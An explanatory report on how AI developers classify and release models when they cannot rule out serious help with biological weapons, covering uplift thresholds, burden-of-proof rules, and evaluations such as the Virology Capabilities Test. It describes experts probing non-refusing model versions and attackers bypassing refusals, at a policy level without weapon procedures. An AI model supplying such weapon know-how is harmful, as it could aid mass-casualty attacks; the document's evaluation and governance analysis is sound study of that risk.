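# Releasing an AI model when serious help with biological weapons cannot be ruled out

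## Uplift, thresholds and the problem of an uncertain result

In May 2025 the AI company Anthropic released a language model, Claude Opus 4, without having determined whether it was too capable for the company's ordinary safeguards. Anthropic had decided in advance that a model would need stronger protection if it could seriously help people with basic scientific training to get a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon, but the company's tests of Opus 4 were inconclusive. Anthropic wrote in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it "could not rule out" the need for stronger protection, so it applied its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards as a precaution. These are safeguards against misuse by a model's users and against theft of the model itself.

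Other companies soon faced the same uncertainty as Anthropic. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their precautions in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background to develop biological weapons. A company can test a model at length and still be unsure, and the reason depends a good deal on what it is trying to measure.

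### Uplift

Uplift is how much more a person can achieve with a model than with other available resources, such as the internet. A model can contain a great deal of alarming knowledge and still give no uplift if a library gives the same help. For this reason, Anthropic aims its ASL-3 safeguards at extended help that adds to "what is already possible without large language models", rather than at single facts that anyone can look up.

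Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) argues that the internet is full of contradictory and misleading material, and that a website cannot help someone whose unfamiliar procedure has just gone wrong. A good enough model might add to what a search engine offers by sorting the reliable material from the unreliable and helping while the work goes on.

Any measurement of uplift needs a baseline, and developers do not agree on one. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, compare a non-expert who has a model with one who has public tools alone. The result depends on which public tools are included, and from which year. If each new model is slightly better than the last, and developers compare it with whatever the public can already use, including older models,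 every comparison will show little uplift even as a novice's absolute ability rises with each release. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, a brief from an industry body of large AI developers, describes this as a problem of shifting goalposts. Fixing the baseline at a past year solves it, but the comparison then becomes less and less like the conditions attackers face. The Forum leaves open the choice between a fixed and a moving baseline.

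Uplift also depends on who receives it. One worry is that a novice, someone with only basic technical training, could make a weapon that others have made before. Another is that an expert could make something new or worse than existing weapons. These worries call for different evidence, because plain instruction might help a novice a great deal, while an expert has already had it and would need help near the limits of the science. The Forum reports that developers fully agree only on the importance of measuring help to low-skilled people, though several also track help to experts. Anthropic has a separate and higher threshold, CB-2, for novel chemical and biological weapons.

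### From intention to attack

An attacker needs more than knowledge. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) divides the creation of a biological threat into five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. To carry out an attack, someone has to succeed at every stage, which means planning it, obtaining materials and equipment, producing enough of the agent in a usable form, and releasing it.

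If someone has a one in ten chance of getting through each of four stages, their chance of getting through all four is one in 10,000. A model that makes the planning stage certain to succeed, and does nothing else, raises that chance to one in 1,000. A model that only doubles the chance at every stage raises it to one in 625. These numbers are invented, and real stages are not independent, but the pattern holds fairly generally. Modest uplift at every stage can raise the chance of success more than perfect help at one stage, and help at one stage does very little for someone who is stuck at another.

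Anthropic reached a similar view after consulting biosecurity specialists. The processes behind these weapons require knowledge and skill, often fail, and frequently have one or more bottleneck steps. Most of the ways a model could add to the risk therefore involve help over a long period and many exchanges, rather than a single answer.

Some barriers are physical. Frontier Model Forum members note that information alone may not be enough for someone who has no laboratory and cannot get dangerous materials. Another barrier is a lack of what biologists call tacit knowledge, meaning skills that are hard to put into words and tricks that nobody wrote down. Hindustan Times cites Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who conducted oral histories of Cold War weapons programmes, as saying that a user who needs the model's help cannot tell when its advice is bad. The people a model could help most are therefore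 also the least able to catch its mistakes.

After making a weapon, an attacker must still use it, a step that people outside the field tend to forget. David Manheim, who runs a research association on long-term risks, notes in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995 had made a chemical weapon but had not worked out where and how to release it. The attack killed 14 people but could have killed many more. Most tests of AI models concentrate on laboratory work. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that evaluates models for biological risk, told Transformer that the operational side is less well understood.

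### Why developers single out biology

By Anthropic's count, every safety policy that a leading developer had published by July 2025 mentioned biological risk, even though general-purpose language models are not built for biology and criminals have plenty of other uses for them. The company gives two reasons. The first is that an attack with a virus, unlike a bomb, could spread far beyond its first target. The second is that laboratory supplies are becoming cheaper, more standardised and easier to get, which weakens an unplanned protection against such attacks. If materials are less of an obstacle, know-how becomes a larger part of the remaining barrier, and a language model can supply know-how.

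OpenAI covers chemical and biological weapons in one category but prioritises biological tests because biological weapons could cause more severe harm. It treats nuclear weapons separately, as a subject for further research, because the decisive expertise is classified and an attacker would need fissile material and specialised equipment that no chatbot can provide.

Historically, though, biological attacks have been very rare. According to Transformer, the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 doctorates in the biological and biomedical sciences a year, yet the deadliest biological attack in modern American history, a series of letters in 2001, killed five people. Lack of skill is evidently not the only reason attacks are rare. Most people do not want to commit mass murder, and those who do seldom have the training. This can be reassuring, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei,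 sees it as the reason for concern, because a model that supplied the skill would leave lack of motive as the main remaining barrier.

The record is too thin to decide between these readings, which also makes estimates of harm uncertain. Google DeepMind calls its estimates for its Gemini 3 Pro model "highly uncertain" because it lacks historical and empirical data. Anthropic places the subject among "low-probability/high-impact scenarios" and says that its staff disagree about the size of the risk.

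### Safety frameworks and the novice threshold

Developers deal with the problem through safety frameworks, which are policies that set out, ideally before a company has built a dangerous model, how it will recognise one and what it will then do. Anthropic (2026) dates the first version of its own, the Responsible Scaling Policy, to September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the policies of twelve companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. On their account, a proper framework covers how risks are identified, analysed and treated, and who decides. Its central rule is that if a measurable sign of danger reaches a certain level, then protection has to reach a matching level. The frameworks began as voluntary, though European and Californian law now refers to them.

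The "if" is usually a capability threshold, a predefined level of dangerous ability at which the developer requires stronger safeguards. A company could in principle set a limit on risk instead, such as a maximum yearly probability of a catastrophe, but nobody knows how to measure that reliably. Frontier Model Forum members have mostly settled on capability as a compromise, because it is easier to test than risk and a better guide to danger than the amount of computing power used in training. Crossing such a threshold removes one reason to think an attack is unlikely, but does not by itself make an attack likely.

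The most common threshold for biology, which may be called the novice threshold, is reached when a model can give people with basic technical training serious help in making known weapons. Fortune (2025) reported that by June 2025 OpenAI was using the term "novice uplift" and expected some of its coming models to reach that level. The table compares OpenAI's definition with the current ones in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

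| Developer and threshold | Who gets the help | What the help achieves | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: non-novel chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) | People with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree | The model can "significantly help" them to create or obtain, and deploy, weapons that could do catastrophic damage | No baseline in the definition itself |
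| OpenAI: High | "Novice" actors, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 |
| Google: CBRN uplift level 1 | "Low to medium resourced actors" | Uplift in reference scenarios that adds "expected harm at severe scale" | A world without generative AI |

These thresholds are similar, but a model could cross one and not another. OpenAI's threshold is whether a novice could create the threat, while Anthropic's also covers deployment, another stage at which an attacker can fail. Google describes the attacker by resources and doesn't mention education. It also includes expected harm in the definition, so its assessors must judge how often people would try and how bad the results would be, as well as what the model can do. In April 2026, Google added a lower "tracked"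 level for attacks whose harm would be significant but not severe.

Baselines have also changed. In May 2025, Anthropic assessed its threshold by comparing full access to the model with the online resources available in 2023. It assumed an attacker with funding, up to a year to spend and no initial specialised expertise. Frontier Model Forum recorded that test alongside an earlier wording, under which help with "obtaining, producing, or deploying" a weapon was enough. The current definition uses "create/obtain and deploy", which, read literally, sets a higher bar because "and" has replaced "or". This may only be a drafting change, since Anthropic was already using the newer phrase in May 2025 to explain the older threshold.

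The larger difficulty is that "significantly" and "meaningful" are vague. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, says it is unclear whether the High threshold means enabling 0.01% of novices or 100% of them. Among a million people with the relevant background, that is the difference between a hundred potential weapon-makers and a million. Frontier Model Forum concedes that developers must still judge how much uplift is too much. Stelling and colleagues found the same vagueness throughout the twelve frameworks. Measured against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, the best framework scored 34% and the median was 18%, and no company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. That is a severe standard for so young a field, and Anthropic has since rewritten its policy. But with thresholds this vague, two careful people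 can look at the same test results and disagree about whether a model has crossed the line.

### Below, above or undetermined

A round of testing can end in three ways. In the first, the model is clearly below the threshold. Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 3.7, released shortly before Opus 4, had improved somewhat on tasks related to biological weapons but was still far enough below the threshold for ordinary safeguards.

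A model may be clearly above the threshold, but this is hard to prove directly. A developer that had people build parts of a real weapon to prove that the model helped would probably breach the Biological Weapons Convention, as Hindustan Times points out. Developers therefore have to infer the dangerous ability from safer substitutes, and no single substitute is likely to be decisive. Frontier Model Forum members recommend weighing many kinds of evidence together, but acknowledge that nobody has yet worked out which combination would be enough.

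The evidence may also leave a model's status undetermined, and company procedures allow for this. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the test results, can conclude that a model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for deeper research before it makes a recommendation. Google sets "alert thresholds" that a model is meant to trigger before it reaches the critical level, and then examines how close the model is. Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026) reported that Helen King, Google DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, said in July 2026 that the company's models had not reached a critical capability level. Her statement does not imply that they were far below it, because "not reached" can also describe a model that nobody has managed to place relative to the threshold.

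More testing does not quickly clear up the doubt. Anthropic found that the closer models come to a threshold, the longer it takes to determine whether they have crossed it. In the meantime, the company has a finished model and must decide whether to release it. From here on, this report is about models in that position.

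## How an undetermined result becomes a decision

Anthropic had decided what to do with such a model before it had one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), in force when Opus 4 came out, allowed a model to stay under the company's ordinary safeguards, known as ASL-2, only if Anthropic could show that the model was far enough below the danger threshold. Otherwise, the company would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". This principle can be called a bias towards caution. How much it demands in practice depends on what counts as showing that a model is far enough below the threshold, and the policy is fairly specific about that.

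### The steps of the rule

Anthropic first makes a preliminary assessment of whether a new model is "notably more capable" than the last one it tested in full. A model qualifies if it shows a fourfold gain in "effective compute" on automated tests in the risky fields. This means that it does as well as the old model would have done with four times the computing power in training, even if part of the improvement came from better methods. A model also qualifies once six months' worth of new techniques for getting more out of a model have accumulated, because the company has no better measure of what those techniques add. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, can order full tests even when neither condition holds. Otherwise, the model does not go through the full tests.

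Anthropic compares each new model with the last one it tested in full, which may not be the last one it released. This helps to catch gradual progress. If three successive releases each bring a 1.6-fold gain, the third would trigger full tests because the combined gain is just over fourfold (1.6 × 1.6 × 1.6), although no single gain would be enough to trigger them.

In the full assessment, Anthropic has to argue that the model is unlikely to reach the threshold, even after improvements that a moderately well-funded group could make. To do this, it has to map the most likely and most harmful ways of misusing the model, and make a compelling case that it has not missed one that accounts for much of the risk. Its tests have to give strong evidence that the model lacks the necessary skills, and it has to check that low scores are not caused by badly designed tests. Its researchers have to try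 hard to draw out the dangerous ability, using a version of the model without the usual training to refuse, because a real attacker might get around the refusals or steal the model. The company also makes an informal forecast of how far the results might rise before the next round of tests.

A model that scores low on every dangerous task can still fail this assessment if Anthropic cannot make a convincing case both that its tests cover the important threats and that its researchers tried as hard as an attacker would. So a company that reports it "could not rule out" a danger may have seen alarming results, or its tests may have been too weak to be reassuring.

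Staff write up the findings in a Capability Report, where they must make a positive case that the model is far enough from the threshold. The report goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decide whether the case succeeds. If they choose to release the model, they must first share the decision, the report and any feedback on it with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees with a role in governing the company. Under this version of the policy, the two executives did not need approval from either body.

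If the case fails, Anthropic has to bring the model up to ASL-3 and check separately that it does not need the level above, ASL-4. Release then depends on showing that the safeguards meet the ASL-3 standard. If the company cannot show this, it has to restrict the model and hold back further training. In a footnote, Anthropic said it expected "a substantial period" in which its models might not be demonstrably close to the threshold but it could not rule out the risk either.

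### Who has to prove what

The opposite rule would keep ordinary safeguards in place until someone showed that the model was dangerous. The two rules lead to different decisions only when a model is not clearly above or below the threshold.

Suppose, for illustration, that after all the tests a company's experts see a 30% chance that a model is over the threshold. If the company strengthens safeguards only when it is 95% sure that the model is over the threshold, the model keeps its ordinary ones. If the company strengthens them unless it is 95% sure that the model is below the threshold, the model gets stronger ones, even though the evidence and the experts' opinion of it are the same. Anthropic's policy describes the standard in words such as "unlikely" and "sufficiently" rather than in percentages, which leaves a good deal of room for argument about how sure the company must be.

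The two rules also create different incentives for testing. If the burden of proof is on those who suspect danger, a company that tests badly finds nothing and can release its model with ordinary safeguards. Under Anthropic's rule, a company that tests badly can't rule out the danger and has to pay for stronger safeguards, which gives it a reason to run better tests. This may be the rule's most useful effect, although it applies only to models that reach the full assessment.

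Another problem with waiting for proof of danger is that developers cannot run tests on real weapons, so the most conclusive evidence left would be an attack. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) says it is not "acceptable to wait and see whether a bio threat event occurs" before deciding how strong safeguards should be. Someone who favors waiting for proof could instead accept strong indirect evidence, such as a trial in which volunteers try harmless laboratory tasks with and without a model. But they would still leave a model under ordinary safeguards while the indirect evidence was mixed, and developers have mostly had mixed evidence.

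The weak point of Anthropic's rule is that the company has to meet the burden of proof and also judges whether it has met it. How strict the rule is in practice depends on the chief executive, who must be persuaded that a model is far enough below the threshold but also runs a business that makes money by releasing models.

### Anthropic's decisions in 2025

After releasing Claude Sonnet 3.7 under ordinary safeguards, Anthropic decided that its next most advanced model, which became Opus 4, would get the stronger ASL-3 safeguards even if nobody had yet established that it needed them. The company wanted the safeguards ready before it was obliged to use them. It also expected to find faults once the safeguards were running, and wanted to start finding them early.

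Anthropic then tested Opus 4, which did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some of the harmless tasks used as proxies for dangerous ones. Some of the outside experts who had tried to get dangerous help from the model reported that it performed qualitatively differently from any they had tested before. Because of these results, Anthropic could not rule out the need for ASL-3, and it was still evaluating Opus 4 when it released the model.

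It is hard to say whether the rule forced this decision. Anthropic wrote in its announcement that its policy "allows us to err on the side of caution" by releasing a model under a higher standard than the company is sure it needs, which sounds like a choice. But it also wrote that the policy requires the higher standard for any model the company has not yet found to be far enough below the threshold. Both descriptions are probably right, since the rule would have required ASL-3 and Anthropic had already chosen it. Because Anthropic had built the safeguards and was keen to try them, Opus 4 is a poor test of whether the rule can restrain a reluctant company.

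Anthropic did not apply ASL-3 to Claude Sonnet 4, which belongs to the same generation as Opus 4. According to the company, Sonnet 4 had improved on Sonnet 3.7, but more modestly than Opus 4 had, and did not come close to the level of concern. Opus 4 was substantially stronger in the tests related to weapons, behaved more worryingly when experts probed it and was better at using tools. So Anthropic judged the two models separately, placing Sonnet 4 below the threshold while it remained unsure about Opus 4.

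Anthropic also had to assess Opus 4 against the next threshold up, which concerned substantial help to the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states with expert teams, and it determined that the model did not need the ASL-4 safeguards attached to that threshold. Similar tests could leave Anthropic unsure about the lower threshold but confident about the higher one, because a rough measurement can be enough to rule out a distant threshold. For example, if someone is known only to be between 170 and 190 centimetres tall, they may or may not be over 180, but they are under 210.

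That second judgement mattered a lot because in May 2025 Anthropic had not yet worked out what ASL-4 would involve, and planned to add the details to its policy later. If it had been unable to rule out the higher threshold too, its own rule would have required safeguards it had not yet specified. A developer that errs on the side of caution can still release a model only if it has a next level of safeguards to apply and the model is clearly below the threshold for the level after that.

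### How provisional the safeguards were

Anthropic applied the ASL-3 safeguards to Opus 4 provisionally. It wrote that it "may remove or adjust the ASL-3 protections" if further evaluation showed that the model had not passed the threshold. The model could then return to ASL-2.

Because the announcement uses the word "may", Anthropic could leave the safeguards on even if it finished the evaluation and found that Opus 4 was below the threshold. To remove safeguards, the announcement requires only that a model has not surpassed the threshold, whereas the policy requires Anthropic to show that a model is "sufficiently" far below it to keep the model out of ASL-3 in the first place. Read literally, this would make it easier to remove safeguards than to avoid adding them. More likely, the announcement was just loosely worded, because otherwise Anthropic could remove a model's safeguards and then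 have to restore them under its own policy.

There is no sign that Anthropic ever removed the ASL-3 protections from Opus 4. Anthropic's history of its policy, updated in May 2026, records no decision to return the model to ASL-2. That is weak evidence, since the history mostly covers policy changes and only occasionally mentions particular models. But a company might well not revisit such a decision. Anthropic had found that settling the status of a model near a threshold takes a long time, and by the time the work is done there is usually a newer and more capable model to assess. Whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3 may never be settled, because nobody has much reason to do the work.

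### OpenAI and ChatGPT agent

On 18 June 2025, less than a month after the release of Opus 4, OpenAI warned that it expected its coming models to reach its High level in biology. It admitted that its assessments relied on hard-to-test assumptions about how people make biological weapons, and that they could not definitively predict real-world misuse. Despite this uncertainty, the company had already put early versions of its planned safeguards on models such as o3, which was still below High, and used the experience to improve its detection systems and fix problems in how its staff review suspicious use. Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) quoted Johannes Heidecke of OpenAI as saying the company needed "near perfection", with people able to quickly catch any harmful use that the automated systems missed.

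OpenAI's leadership decides whether to release a model at the High level. The Safety Advisory Group assesses how much risk remains and how strong the safeguards are, then advises the leadership. A committee of the board oversees the decision. OpenAI can delay a release, limit who gets the model or switch off some of its features. It promised not to release a High model until it was confident that it had reduced the risks enough.

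Four weeks after the warning, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can search the web, run code and carry out multi-step tasks for a user. In its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI reported that it had decided to treat the launch as High, meaning that the model could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. The company did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could do this, but had "chosen to take a precautionary approach".

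The evidence was mixed. The model did no better than earlier ones on one set of questions about laboratory problems in virology. SecureBio found it roughly level with o3 on tasks that depended little on finding and combining sources, and better on tasks that depended on it more. SecureBio's experts thought this ability would be useful to someone with bad intentions. OpenAI also invited seven specialists to spend three to five hours each with a version of the model that did not refuse. They saw potential for substantial help, above all to graduate students and to researchers from other fields who already had laboratory experience. A less experienced user would still need practical skill and judgement, and some of the model's errors could have set even a semi-experienced person back by months. These findings fit poorly with OpenAI's threshold, which is about novices, because the specialists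 saw the clearest benefit for people with laboratory experience.

OpenAI justified its decision mainly by arguing that recent improvements might each look minor, but a series of them can carry a model over the threshold. Its earlier models were already "on the cusp" of High, and this one was somewhat better. As with a moving baseline for uplift, a company that compares each model only with the last may never notice that it has crossed the threshold. Anthropic addresses this problem with a numerical rule, its fourfold trigger, while OpenAI relied on judgement.

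The argument shows only that some model in the series will cross the threshold, not that ChatGPT agent did, and OpenAI did not claim that it had. If models approach a threshold gradually and nobody can tell where it is, a company has to pick a release at which to start acting as if the threshold had been crossed, and any choice will look a little arbitrary.

Nolan (2025) reported OpenAI staff members' own reasons for the safeguards in the Fortune article *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid dangerous bioweapon development*. Boaz Barak, a member of the technical staff, accepted that OpenAI could not "say for sure" that the model would enable a novice to do severe harm, but thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release it without thorough safeguards. He added that the belief that models only repeat what a search engine would find "may have been true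 in 2024" but no longer was. He thought that safety in biology depends largely on few people having the know-how, and that ChatGPT agent without safeguards could bring others closer to it. Keren Gu, a safety researcher, also stressed that OpenAI had turned on the safeguards without definitive evidence.

Barak's argument is stronger than the formal one in some ways, because it doesn't depend on where the threshold lies. He thought the risk was real and the safeguards were the responsible answer to it. But his argument also shows how easily people can confuse failing to rule out a capability with finding it. Nolan's article reports that the High classification "means the model can provide meaningful assistance" to novices, and a few paragraphs later quotes Barak's admission that nobody knew this for sure. The headline makes the same mistake. OpenAI had found only that it couldn't confidently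 rule out that ChatGPT agent could help a novice make a weapon, which is less frightening. A developer that classifies a model as a precaution should probably expect many readers to think it has found that the model is dangerous.

Anthropic used the phrase "err on the side of caution" about which safeguards a whole model should get. OpenAI used it in its June post to describe how it trains its models to answer the general public on sensitive biology, giving high-level insight but leaving out detail that a novice could misuse. OpenAI described its decision about ChatGPT agent as a "precautionary approach", and Google DeepMind used the same term two weeks later.

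### Google DeepMind's alert level

Google DeepMind divides the uncertain zone with alert thresholds, which are meant to flag a model that might reach a critical level before the next round of tests. The alert should come while the model is still some distance below that level.

Google DeepMind ran its full tests on Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a model built to reason at greater length, because it differed so much from the previous model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*, published in August 2025, the company judged that the model had enough technical knowledge, in some scenarios and at some stages, to reach the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. It wrote that it needed more evaluation to establish whether the model had also reached the critical level. In the meantime, it added safeguards and released the model. The Responsibility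 and Safety Council, an internal body, made the company's release decisions.

Google DeepMind later wrote down a rule close to what Anthropic and OpenAI had done in practice. According to its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the company allows a safety margin for the limits of its tests and of its understanding of possible attacks. If it cannot rule out that a model has reached a critical capability level (CCL), it labels the model "cannot rule out being at the CCL" and applies safeguards accordingly. As at Anthropic, the burden is on the company to show that the model has not reached that level. The alert threshold prompts the company to start investigating earlier.

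The Google case is unusual because the company later resolved the doubt. By November 2025 Google DeepMind had finished its analysis of Deep Think and concluded that the model had not reached the critical level. An undetermined result can therefore become a clear one within a few months, although this case is limited evidence of that because the company had changed its definition of the critical level in between. When it released Deep Think, a model reached that level if someone with few resources could use it to get significant help with scientific procedures and so become substantially more able to cause mass casualties. In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) published a third version of its framework, which bases the level on how much extra harm the company expects a model to cause in the real world. Google DeepMind appears from its wording to have cleared Deep Think under the old definition,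 but this is not certain.

The effect of the change is clearer in the next model, Gemini 3 Pro. It did notably better than Deep Think on one set of biology questions and about the same on a difficult virology test, yet under the new framework it did not reach even the alert threshold that Deep Think had reached. Google DeepMind describes the new framework as "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm", and this may well be right, since knowledge that never helps anyone do anything is not dangerous. But Gemini 3 Pro was at least as capable as Deep Think, and it was rated further from the threshold because the threshold had changed.

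In the same report, the company is slightly inconsistent about which of the two burdens of proof it applies. It describes the decision as one about whether its experts "can rule out" severe additional harm, but it summarizes the results by saying that they "do not show evidence" that Gemini 3 Pro would give such help. A lack of evidence for danger would satisfy someone who wanted proof of danger before acting, but it rules the danger out only if the tests were good enough to find it. Google DeepMind has more than a lack of evidence, because outside testers found that the model saved time for trained users but was of little use to people with less training, and sometimes hindered them. The company still kept its biological safeguards on Gemini 3 Pro as a precaution, although it judged the model to be below both levels.

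Google added a stage to this arrangement in April 2026 by introducing tracked levels. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the change, a model that reaches a tracked level triggers proportionate assessment and safeguards when the risk is significant but not yet critical. The added stage means that less depends on any one uncertain result.

### Classifications in 2026

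OpenAI began treating models as High in biology and chemistry in 2025 as an exceptional measure, and the practice has since become fairly routine. In 2026 it did so with GPT-5.5 and with GPT-Rosalind-5.5, which outscored GPT-5.5 on a test about the outcomes of real laboratory procedures. The company still writes that it is "treating this launch as High", much as it did with ChatGPT agent in July 2025, when the wording signalled a doubt that OpenAI went on to explain. Readers can no longer tell from the wording alone whether the company thinks a model has crossed the threshold or merely cannot show that it hasn't.

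xAI, the developer of the Grok models, has a framework of its own. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), from April, separates an assessment of the model's abilities in CBRN, cybersecurity and manipulation from measurements of how it behaves when people try to misuse it. The separation matters for classification, because a model that politely refuses every dangerous request may still have the ability to answer it.

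Google says that none of its models had reached a critical level by July 2026. It classified Gemini 3 Pro as below the threshold but still applied safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High and applied safeguards for that reason. The two companies may have found very different levels of danger, but these labels are poor evidence of it, because the companies define their thresholds differently and each decides for itself how much doubt is enough to act on.

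## What tests of the model alone can and cannot show

Most of the evidence behind these classifications comes from tests that a developer or an outside evaluator runs on the model without a human user. These tests cost much less than experiments on people, and a company can repeat them for every release. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, published *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* in 2025. The analysis found that automatically graded question sets made up around 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

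### Ruling out by failure on something easier

Nobody can test a model on a real weapon, so evaluators use a rule-out test, a task that is much easier than the dangerous one but needs some of the same skills. If the model fails, it almost certainly couldn't do the dangerous task. For example, a model that can't work out why a routine laboratory procedure went wrong won't be able to guide a beginner through a long series of harder ones.

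Success on the easy task proves much less. Suppose, with invented numbers, that evaluators see a 10% chance that a model is dangerous. A dangerous model would pass the easy test 98% of the time, and a harmless one 80% of the time. If the model fails, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 1%. If it passes, the chance rises only to 12%. Epoch AI takes the same view of real biology tests, treating poor results as a good sign but good results as "highly ambiguous".

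This was good enough for weak models, because they failed the tests. Once models started to pass, evaluators could write harder tests, but only up to a point, because a rule-out test has to be too hard for the model and still easier than the dangerous task. As models improve, fewer tasks meet both conditions, and for a model already at the threshold, none do. This is probably part of why Anthropic found that assessments take longer near a threshold.

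Failing a test that is harder than the dangerous task does not show that a model is safe. SecureBio's World-Class Biology questions, for example, cover things that only a handful of specialists know. A model could fail most of them and still greatly help a novice make a known weapon, because that requires ordinary laboratory competence and little cutting-edge knowledge.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

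Some rule-out tests no longer work because models score too well on them. The clearest example is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which measures how well a model can troubleshoot laboratory work with viruses. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists contributed more than 500 questions from their own experience. Each question describes an experiment and asks what went wrong or what to do next. Other experts reviewed the questions without knowing who had written them, and SecureBio removed any that non-experts could answer by searching the web. That left 322 questions, 221 of them with an image. They cover standard methods that someone could misuse, but SecureBio excluded material it thought too hazardous.

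In the usual version, the model must pick all the correct statements from a list and no others. Partly right answers get no credit. SecureBio also gave the test to expert virologists, who averaged 22.1% on questions matched to the areas they said they knew best.

Virologists who get four out of five questions wrong on the test aren't necessarily wrong that often at work. There, they can ask a colleague when they get stuck, which the test doesn't reproduce. The official answer to each question is what a few specialists agreed on, and SecureBio found that individual experts were worse than it had expected at identifying that consensus. Models were surprisingly good at it, perhaps because their training data contain the scattered advice of hundreds of specialists.

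The first model to beat the median expert, Gemini 1.5 Pro, came out in February 2024. Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, found that the top score on the text-only questions more than quadrupled between November 2022 and April 2025. The table shows scores on the full test. The score for Claude Opus 4.5 comes from TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a compilation of test results. The last four scores come from SecureBio's reports on its pre-release tests of OpenAI models, including *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* and *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (December 2026).

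| Who took the test | Date of model or test | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists, in their own specialities | Original baseline | 22.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | October 2024 | 33.6% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 43.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 48% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 52.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | About 54% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About 58% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | About 61% |

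Small gaps in the table may not mean much because the set-ups varied, but the overall trend is clear. By April 2026, SecureBio had found that GPT-5.5 outscored every virologist who had taken the test. Models may pick the right statements from clues in the wording, so SecureBio wrote a second version of the VCT with fewer such clues. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on that version as well.

The scores for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra are "refusal-corrected", meaning SecureBio left out the questions the model refused to answer. If a model refuses 60 of 100 questions and gets 30 of the other 40 right, it scores 30% when refusals count as wrong and 75% after correction. The corrected score is the better guide to what the model knows, but not to what the public can get out of it. It is also less reliable when a model refuses many questions, because the ones it answers may be easier or harder than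 the ones it refuses. SecureBio reports that Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions on a related test about dangerous pathogens, so its high corrected score is based on less than a tenth of the test.

Anthropic and Epoch AI have disagreed about whether the VCT is "saturated", meaning no longer useful as a test. Anthropic declared in May 2025 that it was, because even Claude Sonnet 3.7 had beaten the virologists. Epoch AI thought this was probably a mistake, since the best score at the time was o3's 43.8% and faulty questions were unlikely to account for the rest. Epoch was right that scores could still improve, as the top score rose by another 17 points in about a year and a half. The VCT could therefore still measure progress, but it could no longer clear a model that scored above the experts' average, which was the threshold Anthropic had set.

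The test may not measure progress for much longer. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation problems, notes that a test can saturate well below 100% if the best models score about the same, and by late 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra were close together at the top. SecureBio had also noticed that models consistently disagreed with the official answers to some questions, and the experts may not always be right. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) proposes examining how a model solves tasks as well as how often it succeeds, and using earlier models as a reference to predict its performance on harder questions. That could keep old tests useful for longer, but it would only predict performance on test questions. Whether that performance translates into help with building a weapon would be as uncertain as before.

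A high VCT score shows that a model can give good advice to someone who asks a good question. SecureBio acknowledges that asking such a question takes some expertise, although it thinks that tutorials and patient guidance from AI models could teach a beginner enough to ask one. In a 2025 laboratory trial, however, models frequently gave novices incorrect advice, according to an analysis by SecureBio and RAND listed in Homeland Security News Wire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*.

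### Long tasks, agents and expert questioning

In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk about SecureBio's research, Cai points out that the VCT covers only single exchanges. Building a weapon would take a long chain of steps, and a model that answers each question well might still lose track of the plan or make a single mistake that ruins the attempt. Developers therefore also test models on longer tasks.

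Anthropic tested Opus 4 on two long virology tasks developed with SecureBio and two consultancies. The model had to design a workflow and write laboratory protocols, and succeeded only if it got every part right. Anthropic set two thresholds in advance. A score below 50% would count towards ruling the danger out, and a score above 80% would count towards "ruling in" the need for ASL-3. Anything in between called for more evaluation. Allowed five attempts, Opus 4 scored 83% on one task, just above the upper threshold, and 72% on the other, within the range that called for more evaluation.

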